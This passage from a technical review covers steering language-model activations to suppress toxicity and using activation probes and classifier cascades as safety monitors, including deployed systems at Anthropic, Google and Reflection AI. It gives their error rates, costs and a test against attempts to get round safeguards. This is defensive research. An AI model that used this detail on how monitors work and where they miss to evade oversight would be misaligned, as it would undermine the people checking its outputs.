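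Ablation and constant steering also differ in how much they subtract. Suppose a feature has a maximum activation of 40, and in a 20-token continuation it is active only once, at 10. Ablation subtracts 10 at that one token, while constant steering at strength 1 subtracts 40 at all 20. Goyal and colleagues tried scaling the subtraction by the feature's average activation instead of its maximum, but the average was so close to zero that steering had little effect.

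Ablation may also come too late. A feature found using swear words may respond only once a swear word is in the text, so zeroing it can affect later words but can't prevent that one. Other features may also carry some of the same information, particularly when a large SAE has split a broad feature into narrow ones.

An experiment on a different kind of content gives a clearer view of how far a feature has to move. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make Gemma models fail questions about hazardous biology. In gemma-2b-it they studied a feature for evolution and natural selection, whose activation reached at most 10.88 on their texts. They clamped it to a series of values wherever it was active, and recorded the answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats:

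| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | No noticeable change; probability of the correct answer above 0.99 |
| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | The correct answer becomes less likely |
| −18 to −20 | Probability of one wrong answer above 0.99 |

The model changed its answer only when the feature's value was negative and nearly twice the size of its highest positive value. This agrees with the toxicity results, where steering at high strengths had a much larger effect than ablation.

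Such large changes may work partly by disrupting the model. Farrell and colleagues tested this by pushing along random SAE directions whenever the biology features were active. The random directions were much less effective than the biology features' own directions in gemma-2-2b-it, but just as effective in gemma-2b-it, so the direction may not have mattered in that model.

The per-token results help separate the effect of the subtraction's size from the effect of how many tokens it reaches. Per-token steering acts on roughly the same tokens as ablation but subtracts far more from each. In Gemma, it came close to constant steering at layer 20, which suggests that ablation was weak there mainly because it subtracted too little. In GPT-2, per-input steering was better than per-token steering, so reaching more tokens also helped. This comparison is only approximate, because per-token steering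 can use several features at once. The published mask also leaves out the encoder's offset b_enc, so it could switch on for some tokens where the feature is inactive.

Steering can reduce toxicity even when it is applied to only some tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, combined the ten SAE features that differed most between toxic and harmless prompts into one direction, then decided at random whether to steer each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. One prompt was a profane chat message from someone who wanted to ask a girl out. Without steering, the model's continuation had the writer swear about being depressed, while the fully steered and half-steered versions both ended with "im so tired of this".

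Steering fewer tokens also did less damage. In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best steering strength was usually higher when they steered fewer tokens, but they measured this while making text more fearful, not less toxic.

### Do the model's abilities survive?

Goyal and colleagues conclude that SAE steering preserves general knowledge and reasoning. They tested ablation and constant steering at strength 2.5 on seven benchmarks, including school science questions (ARC), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and choosing a sensible ending for a text (HellaSwag). Most changes in score were within the margin of error. The largest drops were about 6% for GPT-2 on BoolQ and 2% for Gemma on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

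For GPT-2, these results are weak evidence. Constant steering at the same strength made nearly all of its writing incoherent, yet its benchmark scores hardly changed. The benchmarks don't require the model to write anything, only to assign probabilities to the listed answers, which the software then compares. GPT-2 Small also scores close to chance on several of them (about 50% for questions with two options and 25% for those with four), so its accuracy had little room to fall. Goyal and colleagues may be right to suggest that the steered model still has its knowledge but struggles to find replacement words, although near-chance scores can't establish this.

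The stable scores under ablation are unsurprising for both models because benchmark questions contain little toxic language. The ablated features would rarely be active, so ablation would change almost nothing. Constant steering is a better test because it affects every token, but the published scores average two layers in each model, which could hide a larger loss in one layer.

The claim is more credible for Gemma, which scores far enough above chance for a loss to be detectable. In Rodríguez and colleagues' experiments, the unmodified Gemma-2-2B scored 53.1% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Activation transport lowered its score by 1.8 points, or about 6% of its margin above chance. Llama-3-8B lost 0.8 points, about 2% of its margin. Activation transport is a different method, but these results show that suppressing toxicity can cause a small, measurable loss of accuracy in a model of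 this size.

Farrell and colleagues made such tests more sensitive by putting the four options of each question in all 24 possible orders and keeping only the questions that the unmodified model answered correctly every time. A model that always chose option A would be right in only six of the 24 orders. The model gemma-2b-it answered 44% of the biology questions correctly with the options in their original order, but only 13.5% in all 24 orders. On unrelated questions selected the same way, suppressing biology features in gemma-2-2b-it did more damage than RMU, a fine-tuning method for removing knowledge. Running the toxicity experiments on questions selected this way would show whether Gemma keeps its abilities.

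*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes amplifying features in Phi-3 Mini that make the model refuse unsafe requests. Duan (2026) reports in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* that this steering improved safety but degraded unrelated capabilities.

A detoxified model should also still be able to discuss toxic language, for example to explain why a slur is harmful. Goyal and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B-it about the history of a swear word and the harm done by slurs while applying per-token steering at strengths 1 and 2. In the published examples, the model still gave relevant explanations. The main difference was that steering sometimes altered the offensive words, as in one answer where the swear word appeared only as "f". The researchers judged these answers by reading them, without a scored test.

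## Adjusting suppression to the text, and its side effects

A fixed steering strength changes harmless tokens as much as toxic ones, and a strength that suits ordinary writing may be too weak for a profane prompt. Goyal and colleagues' thresholds partly solved these problems by switching steering on and off. Newer methods use the text to calculate how far to move the activations, which of their numbers to change, or which direction to push them in.

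### The trade-off between strength and fluency

Wang and colleagues measured the side effects of stronger steering in LLaMA-3-8B on ParaDetox, varying the number of attention heads steered and the strength α. Each cell below gives average toxicity, perplexity and fluency (rated from 0 to 2 by GPT-4o mini). Without steering, the three figures were 0.475, 13.0 and 1.47.

| Heads steered | α = 5 | α = 10 |
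|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.386 / 13.3 / 1.28 | 0.298 / 14.5 / 1.24 |
| 36 | 0.364 / 13.4 / 1.37 | 0.226 / 21.9 / 0.79 |
| 72 | 0.323 / 14.0 / 1.28 | 0.011 / 29.9 / 0.45 |

With 18 heads, doubling the strength lowered toxicity by 0.088 and hardly affected fluency. With 72 heads, it almost eliminated toxicity, but perplexity more than doubled and fluency fell by about two thirds. Much of that text was probably incoherent, so the score of 0.011 is poor evidence that the method can make readable text harmless. (The paper's text gives lower toxicity scores for 18 and 72 heads, which do not match its table.)

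The effect differed in other models. In Mistral-7B with 18 heads, raising the strength α from 2 to 5 cut toxicity from 0.289 to 0.046 but raised perplexity from 9.5 to 71.8. In Qwen-7B with 72 heads, doubling α made the text less fluent and slightly more toxic.

Running a method at many strengths and plotting toxicity against perplexity gives its trade-off curve. To compare two methods fairly, researchers limit how much each may raise perplexity or lower accuracy, then measure how much toxicity remains.

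### DSAS: a different strength for each token

Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), which first appeared in December 2025, is an add-on for existing steering methods. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, apply it to toxicity in four steps:

1. Take 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic target sentences and 32 other non-toxic sentences, called controls, from RealToxicityPrompts.
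2. Use the toxic and target sentences to build an ordinary steering method, such as a difference of means.
3. In each layer, average the activations over the tokens of each sentence, and train a probe to tell toxic sentences from controls. The probe's output g(x), called the gate, lies between 0 and 1.
4. During generation, calculate g(x) for every token and use it to mix the original vector x with the steered vector T(x):

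x′ = (1 − g(x))x + g(x)T(x)

For constant steering, T(x) = x − αv, so the formula becomes x′ = x − g(x)αv. In the earlier example with v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 6, constant steering moved a harmless token from (4, −3) to (0.4, −7.8). With g(x) = 0.05, the token would move only to (3.82, −3.24).

The probe learns from sentence averages because nobody has labelled the individual tokens, and a toxic sentence may begin with harmless ones. With so few sentences and thousands of numbers per vector, a probe could separate the groups using random differences. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore compress each average to five numbers before training the probe.

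The DSAS tests used prompts from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, a dataset designed to provoke toxic replies. The table gives the toxicity of the replies, in percent, at the steering strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. LinEAS is a version of activation transport that trains all the layers together. CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer, like DSAS, adapt steering to the input. CAST, for example, switches steering on when the activations are similar enough to a chosen direction.

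| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

DSAS improved both steering methods in all three models. It does less damage to harmless text, so a developer can raise the overall steering strength further before reaching the same limits.

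Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also steered a model away from bananas, as an inoffensive stand-in for toxicity. Given the start of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model with constant steering began writing about computer code. With DSAS it continued the story, because its gate limits steering on text that doesn't need it. Text that does need steering can still come out garbled. For a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, DSAS at twice the strength removed the bananas but produced sentences such as "He lives in the file".

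DSAS depends on how well the probe separates the two groups. If the probe does no better than chance, its output stays near 0.5 and every token, toxic or not, receives about half the steering.

### GAPS: choosing which numbers to change

When DSAS steers a token, it still adds a multiple of the whole steering vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, argue that this changes many numbers unnecessarily. Some carry no information about toxicity, and others already have values typical of harmless text. GAPS, released in September 2026, works as follows:

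1. Build a difference-of-means steering vector from toxic and non-toxic examples, pointing towards the non-toxic ones.
2. For each number in the activation vector, calculate the AUROC with which it separates the two groups. Keep the number only if its AUROC is far enough from 0.5, the value expected by chance.
3. For each number, fit one bell curve to its values on toxic text and another to its values on non-toxic text.
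4. At each token, change a number only if it passed step 2 and its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. A token-level method such as CAST or DSAS still sets the overall strength.

The threshold in step 2 is seven standard deviations from chance, where one standard deviation is

σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂))

and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples. With 700 of each, σ₀ is 0.0154, so GAPS keeps only numbers with an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61. An AUROC far below 0.5 is also informative, since it means that the number tends to be lower on toxic text.

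As an example of step 4, suppose a number averages 4 on toxic text and 1 on non-toxic text, with the same spread in both. The curves cross at 2.5, so GAPS would lower a value of 3 but leave a value of 2 unchanged.

Fereidouni and colleagues generated ten continuations for each RealToxicityPrompts prompt and measured the share that a classifier marked as toxic. They allowed perplexity to rise by 5% and the average probability of the correct MMLU answer to fall by 3%.

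| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with the AUROC test only | 2.06% | 3.18% |
| DSAS with the bell-curve test only | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

Most of the improvement comes from the bell-curve test. Adding the AUROC test helped further in Gemma but made the result slightly worse in Qwen, so the drop to 0.48% may not carry over to other models. The best strength for each method was also picked from these same results, which favours low scores. The bell-curve test assumes that toxic and harmless text are equally common. Most deployed models process far more harmless text, so a developer could require stronger evidence of toxicity before changing a number.

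GAPS also changes the direction of the steering vector. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and only the first number passes both tests, GAPS steers with a multiple of (0.6, 0). If a toxicity feature is spread thinly over many numbers, GAPS could drop much of its vector, because each number might separate the groups too weakly to pass the AUROC test.

### Local steering: a vector built from similar examples

A single average direction may suit insults better than threats, or the reverse. In local steering, Wang and colleagues build a new vector for each input:

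1. Find the k training pairs whose activations are most similar to those of the input. Each pair consists of a toxic sentence and a non-toxic paraphrase.
2. For each chosen attention head, subtract its output on the toxic sentence from its output on the paraphrase.
3. Average these differences, giving more weight to the most similar pairs. If sⱼ is the similarity of pair j, its weight is proportional to exp(τsⱼ), where τ sets how strongly similarity counts.
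4. Mix the result with the global vector, which is the average difference over all pairs:

v_mix = (1 − λ)v_local + λv_global

5. Add ασv_mix to the head's output, where σ is the standard deviation of the activation differences for that head.

They tested the method on LLaMA-3-8B with ToxiGen prompts, using α = 5 and λ = 0.25. Each cell gives toxicity followed by perplexity.

| Heads steered | Global vector | Local, k = 64 | Local, k = 128 | Local, k = 256 |
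|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.238 / 12.9 | 0.240 / 15.3 | 0.222 / 14.0 | 0.219 / 13.7 |
| 36 | 0.183 / 13.0 | 0.236 / 15.9 | 0.222 / 14.8 | 0.173 / 14.8 |

The best local setting left slightly less toxicity than the best global one (0.173 against 0.183), but it also raised perplexity, so this comparison doesn't show that local steering gives a better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. The results for smaller k count against the idea that similar examples give a better direction. If they did, using only the closest pairs should have helped, but toxicity was highest with 64 pairs. An average over so few pairs may be too noisy.

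Local steering must also search the training examples for every input, which Wang and colleagues say could make it too slow for busy real-time services. DSAS and GAPS need only a few extra calculations per token. Because local steering has no gate, it also changes harmless inputs.

### Learning the strength from example answers

A gate that detects toxicity well may not set the best suppression strength. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, train the strength directly. Their method, CLAS, adds (c·x + b)d to each activation vector x, where d is a fixed direction found with a probe and c·x + b is the strength. Training adjusts only the vector c and the number b in each layer to make a few example answers more likely. Ten examples were enough for each task.

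They compared CLAS with DSAS and a fixed strength on eleven tasks, including translation, solving mathematics problems and refusing toxic requests. With difference-of-means directions in Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 69.0% with a fixed strength, 67.7% with DSAS and 82.2% with CLAS. DSAS and the fixed strength also had similar accuracy in the other models.

This result doesn't contradict the toxicity experiments. Hsu and colleagues tested each steered model on prompts that called for the behaviour, so their tests didn't measure DSAS's main advantage, which is leaving other text alone. CLAS has not yet been shown to be useful against toxicity. On the task of refusing toxic requests, it averaged 94.5% across four models, compared with 95.0% for a fixed strength.

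CLAS also makes it harder to tell whether a direction causes a behaviour. With a random direction, it reached 72.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 32.0% for a fixed strength with random directions. A good result after training the strength is therefore weak evidence that the researchers have found the right feature.

### Damage to unrelated abilities

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2024) showed how much damage constant steering can do in experiments on Phi-3 Mini. Researchers at EleutherAI and Microsoft clamped the model's refusal feature to 10 or 12. The table also includes a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

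| Setting | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Benchmark accuracy fell in every broad subject area, including mathematics, and on MMLU the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so refusals did not cause the lower scores.

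Amplifying an unrelated feature for Western philosophy did similar damage. In one answer, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A large constant change to the activations seems harmful whatever it represents. Clamping a refusal feature in Llama-3.1-8B also lowered its MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%, so the problem was not limited to Phi-3 Mini.

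The researchers suggested steering only when a prompt classifier was uncertain whether a request was safe. DSAS and GAPS apply a similar idea inside the model. In their tests, they reduced toxicity by more than half while lowering MMLU scores by no more than 3%. That is a large improvement on the 2024 results, although suppressing toxicity and amplifying refusal are different tasks.

Models can still lose narrower skills without a clear change in MMLU scores or perplexity. Hsu and colleagues steered models towards one task and then tested them on all eleven. General instruction following barely changed, but performance on some specialised tasks fell considerably.

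### Discussion of slurs, and refusals

In Goyal and colleagues' examples, the steered Gemma-2-2B-it could still discuss slurs, but Wang and colleagues warn that detoxification could suppress legitimate speech and silence marginalised groups. Gates are unlikely to solve this, because a question about a slur contains the words that activate them. Developers could include discussions of slurs among the control sentences for DSAS, so that the probe learns to exempt them from suppression. The published experiments used ordinary non-toxic sentences as controls and did not test this.

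Steering can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the steering direction is unrelated to safety. Developers should recheck how a steered model responds to harmful requests.

### Do prompting and fine-tuning work better?

The AxBench results from Wu and colleagues raised doubts about whether developers should steer models at all. The benchmark tests whether a method can make Gemma-2 models work a given concept into their answers. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

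3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer that ignores the concept therefore earns nothing. Averaged over two layers in each of two models, the results were:

| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small change to the activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trains a small addition to the weights) | 0.615 |
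| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

Every steering method made the model follow instructions less well as its strength increased. Prompting did not have this effect and was also the simplest method to apply.

AxBench measures how well methods add a concept, which is a different problem from suppressing one. Adding a concept requires steering in every answer, so a gate would help little. Prompting works only if the model follows instructions, and determined users can sometimes get around a prompt. In the Phi-3 Mini experiments, the system prompt preserved accuracy far better than clamping did, but the model still complied with about 30% of the unsafe requests.

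Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor automatic descriptions of their features. They matched features to the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the strength for each feature. On several of the sites, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

This comparison favours the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each site, but the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original 500 concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels and stayed ahead. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for deployed products.

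The results for CLAS are stronger evidence against fine-tuning, since Hsu and colleagues tested all the methods on the same tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, CLAS averaged 86.3% over ten of these tasks, compared with 78.8% for LoRA and 76.8% for a version of ReFT. It also led in the 8B and 70B Llama models, but both fine-tuning methods beat it in the 1B model. However, CLAS had more data than the other methods, because it used up to 200 labelled prompts per task to find its direction, in addition to the ten example answers that every method received.

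### The examples behind the direction

Steering may also work poorly because of the examples used to find the direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier analyses suggest the dataset often explains the success of steering better than the model. Almost all steering methods depend on contrasting examples, which *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) acknowledges as an inherent limitation.

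Researchers disagree about what makes a good set of examples. *Signatures of Steerability* proposes that steering should be more reliable when the two groups of activations are clearly separated, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that separation predicts success poorly. In its experiments, larger datasets reduced the average difference between the groups but improved steering and raised the best steering strength. It recommends collecting more examples rather than searching for the most extreme contrasts.

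Developers therefore need enough examples of each kind of toxicity they want to suppress. A gate trained mainly on profanity may not activate for polite threats, and a direction built from the same examples may also miss them. DSAS used only 32 toxic sentences, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that it became more reliable with more data.

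## Turning feature activations into flags

To flag toxic text, a program reads a toxicity feature's activation at each token, combines the activations into one score and compares that score with a threshold. It then lets the text pass, blocks it or escalates it to a larger model or a person for a more careful check.

### Reading the feature while the model runs

Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes software that runs such checks on a model in use. As a demonstration, Khatri trained a linear probe on GPT-2's residual stream, using comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset of news comments. The probe read the last token of the user's prompt at layer 6, with a threshold of 0.5. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025, so GPT-2 answered it. An insult scored 0.991, so the software stopped the reply after one token.

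A developer can run a probe inline or asynchronously. With an inline probe, the model waits for the score before it continues, so the probe can stop the reply. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without slowing it down, but can only report what it finds. The developer also has to decide whether the software should let the text through (fail open) or stop it (fail closed) if an inline probe takes too long.

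The probes themselves take little time to run. On a laptop, eight small inline neural networks added 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the time GPT-2 needed to produce one. The share would be larger on a graphics processor, where the model runs much faster.

Stopping a reply can still come too late to keep a slur off the screen. A slur may be only one or two tokens long, and in vLLM, a program that serves many users at once, at least one more token appears after the one that triggered the stop. To prevent this, a developer has to hold back each token until its score arrives.

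### Combining the token scores

Four common ways of combining scores are the mean, the maximum, the highest average over a short window, and the highest value of an exponential moving average. The last of these updates a running score e at each token j:

eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)eⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the token's own score and α sets how quickly older tokens fade. The running score starts at 0.

Suppose two responses have eight tokens each. The first contains a two-token insult, and its tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The second is harmless, but one ambiguous word scores 0.9 and the other seven tokens score 0.1 each.

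| Method | Response with the insult | Harmless response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Highest two-token average | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the mean misses the insult and the maximum flags both responses. The two moving averages flag only the insult. But they would miss a single-token slur, because it would look just like the ambiguous word.

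The best method depends on how the harm is spread through the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes detected conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Methods that used every token worked best: the plain mean and two weighted means, including attention pooling. Judging the stakes usually required the whole conversation.

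Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had the opposite problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They wanted to find requests for help with cyberattacks, which could be a few lines in a prompt of up to a million tokens. They trained the probes below only on short prompts, then tested them on long ones.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
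|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum (ten learned scores, added together) | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention pooling within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging activations over the whole prompt diluted the signal from a harmful request until it disappeared. Taking the maximum found almost every attack, but it also meant that any of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a harmless prompt could trigger a flag. Pooling within short windows was a good compromise. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

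Flagging one slur in a long answer calls for the maximum activation or a short window of tokens, while sustained contempt without any offensive word may be visible only in the average activation.

Training raises a related problem, because labels usually apply to a whole text. If a toxic reply begins politely, a probe trained on every token learns to treat the polite opening as toxic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the report on a safety system at Anthropic. They weight the training loss at each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's current score averaged over the last 16 tokens. Tokens with low averaged scores then have little effect on the loss, so the probe can give the polite opening a low score without a large penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless text gets a large weight and penalty.

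### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold lowers both recall (the share of toxic items flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged). A developer can set an acceptable false positive rate and accept the resulting recall, or weight each kind of error by how much it matters. Kramár and colleagues used weights, choosing the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. They gave flags on ordinary harmless prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and flags on harmless prompts that resembled attacks 2. One extra percentage point of false flags on ordinary prompts counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. For toxicity, the harmless prompts that resemble attacks might be history lessons about slurs or messages in which a user reports abuse.

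SAE features allow an even simpler rule. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts in each language to score every feature f in a layer:

Δ_f = P(f is active | toxic) − P(f is active | clean)

A feature counts as active if its activation is above zero at any token. The method keeps up to ten features with the highest Δ_f and flags a text if any of them is active, so nobody has to train a classifier or interpret the features. Anyone checking a flag can see which feature caused it and at which word. Adding a feature can create both correct and false flags but can't remove any, and adding more than a few helped little.

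On English text, the rule reached an F1 above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. F1 here is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. (It is unrelated to the word-overlap F1 used to test DPO.)

### Error rates for toxicity detectors

No published activation probe for toxic language appears to report recall at a fixed, low false positive rate on real traffic. The available results are harder to use:

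- Khatri's probes had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85 on 300 test comments. Khatri warns that they are not a usable toxicity detector.
- *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compares SAE features with raw activations for detecting toxicity in several languages. In Gemma-2-9B, both scored between about 0.76 and 0.80, so the SAE features neither helped nor hurt much.
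- Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, trained an SAE on Llama-3-8B with one feature reserved for toxicity. Its activation rose steadily with the text's Perspective score, including on a dataset the SAE had not seen in training, but they give no recall or false positive rate.
- *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an F1 of 0.96 and a false positive rate of 2% on a collection of test prompts.

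Some of these labels come from other software. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, for example, labels a response toxic if a text classifier gives it a score of at least 0.5. A probe trained on such labels learns to imitate the classifier, including its mistakes.

*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest comparable figures. Its detector uses the scores that Llama-2-7B gives to each possible first token of its reply, rather than hidden activations. Words such as "Sorry" score higher after a toxic prompt, even when the model goes on to answer it. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, the detector caught 81.2% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 42.5% at 0.1%. Llama Guard, a separate language model trained to classify text, caught 49.7% and 5.3% at the same rates. The results at 0.1% are rough, because that rate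 allows only about five false flags among the 4,721 harmless test prompts. "Toxic" here includes attempts to make the model break its rules, as well as rude or hateful language.

### How many flags are correct

Even a good detector produces mostly false flags when toxic text is rare. Suppose that a model writes a million responses and 0.5% of them are toxic. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, close to the result on ToxicChat, then gives:

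- 80% of 5,000 toxic responses = 4,000 correct flags
- 1% of 995,000 harmless responses = 9,950 false flags

Only 4,000 of the 13,950 flags, or 29%, are correct. In general,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of responses that are toxic, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. About 7% of the ToxicChat test prompts are toxic, so the same detector's flags would be about 86% correct there. A balanced test set is more misleading still. If a detector has 90% recall and 90% precision on equal numbers of toxic and clean texts, its false positive rate is 10%. Among the million responses, only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

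Raising the threshold until the false positive rate is 0.1% would increase the share of correct flags to about 68%, based on the ToxicChat figures, but the detector would miss more than half of the toxic responses.

A cascade applies a second, more accurate check to only the flagged responses. The table shows how this would affect the million responses. In the second row, the second check confirms the flag on 90% of the toxic responses it receives and 5% of the harmless ones.

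| Setup | Responses the second stage reads | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | None | 4,000 | 9,950 | 29% |
| With a second stage | 13,950 | 3,600 | 498 | 88% |
| Second stage makes similar mistakes, confirming 40% of harmless responses | 13,950 | 3,600 | 3,980 | 47% |
| Looser first stage (95% recall, 5% false positives), original second stage | 54,500 | 4,275 | 2,488 | 63% |

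The second stage checks 1.4% of the responses and removes most of the false flags. It can't recover toxic responses that the first stage missed, so overall recall falls from 80% to 72%. Loosening the first stage raises recall to 85.5%, but it also creates more work for the second stage and more false flags. The third row shows that the second stage helps much less if both stages wrongly flag the same harmless texts, so the two should make different mistakes.

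### Cascades in published systems

The best-documented cascades target misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, not toxic language. Their accuracy doesn't carry over to toxicity, because a request for help with an attack can be polite and an insult may do no other harm. Their design and running costs are more likely to carry over.

McKenzie and colleagues send a conversation to a larger classifier when the probe's score is inconclusive. They rank all conversations by probe score, send a chosen percentage nearest the middle, and average the two scores for those. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as using that model on all of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe alone had a recall of 43%, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. They conclude that neither should be used alone where a false flag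 directly affects a user.

The Gemini cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending Flash about 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also had a lower error than Flash, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

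In Anthropic's system, a linear probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the final score is

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the final score would have led to a refusal for 0.05%. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false positive rate.

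They also tested whether a probe and a classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get round the safeguards, the scores of an earlier probe and a Haiku-based classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe needed far less compute than either classifier. The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The probe takes the main model's activations, while a separate classifier takes only the text.

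A more accurate probe might need no second stage. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one at Reflection AI for the company's Beam-501B model, using a small recurrent network that carries forward a summary of earlier tokens. They divided conversations into passages and labelled each one separately, so that a harmless refusal after a harmful request would not count as harmful. This made the probe better at locating harm, but using one label per conversation was better for detecting whether a conversation contained any. Developers of a toxicity monitor face the same choice when a user is abusive and the model stays polite.

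| System | Harm it looks for | How much it catches | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues, probe alone | Situations where mistakes could do serious harm | 43% | 1% | About a millionth of a language-model classifier's |
| Kramár and colleagues, probe alone | Requests for help with cyberattacks | 91.4% of short attacks | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts | Less than 1/10,000 of a language-model classifier's |
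| Cunningham and colleagues, cascade | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | All but one serious attack method in about 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of traffic | About 1/40 of running a classifier on everything |
| Alfano and colleagues, probe alone | Harmful requests and help with cyberattacks | 93.1% of harmful passages | 5.44% of harmless test conversations; 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions | 0.6% less output with an extra processor, 4.8% less without |

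On the ordinary coding sessions, language-model classifiers had a false-alarm rate of at most 0.09%, even lower than that of Reflection AI's probe. But they processed each session all at once, so they had fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

### Rules over several features

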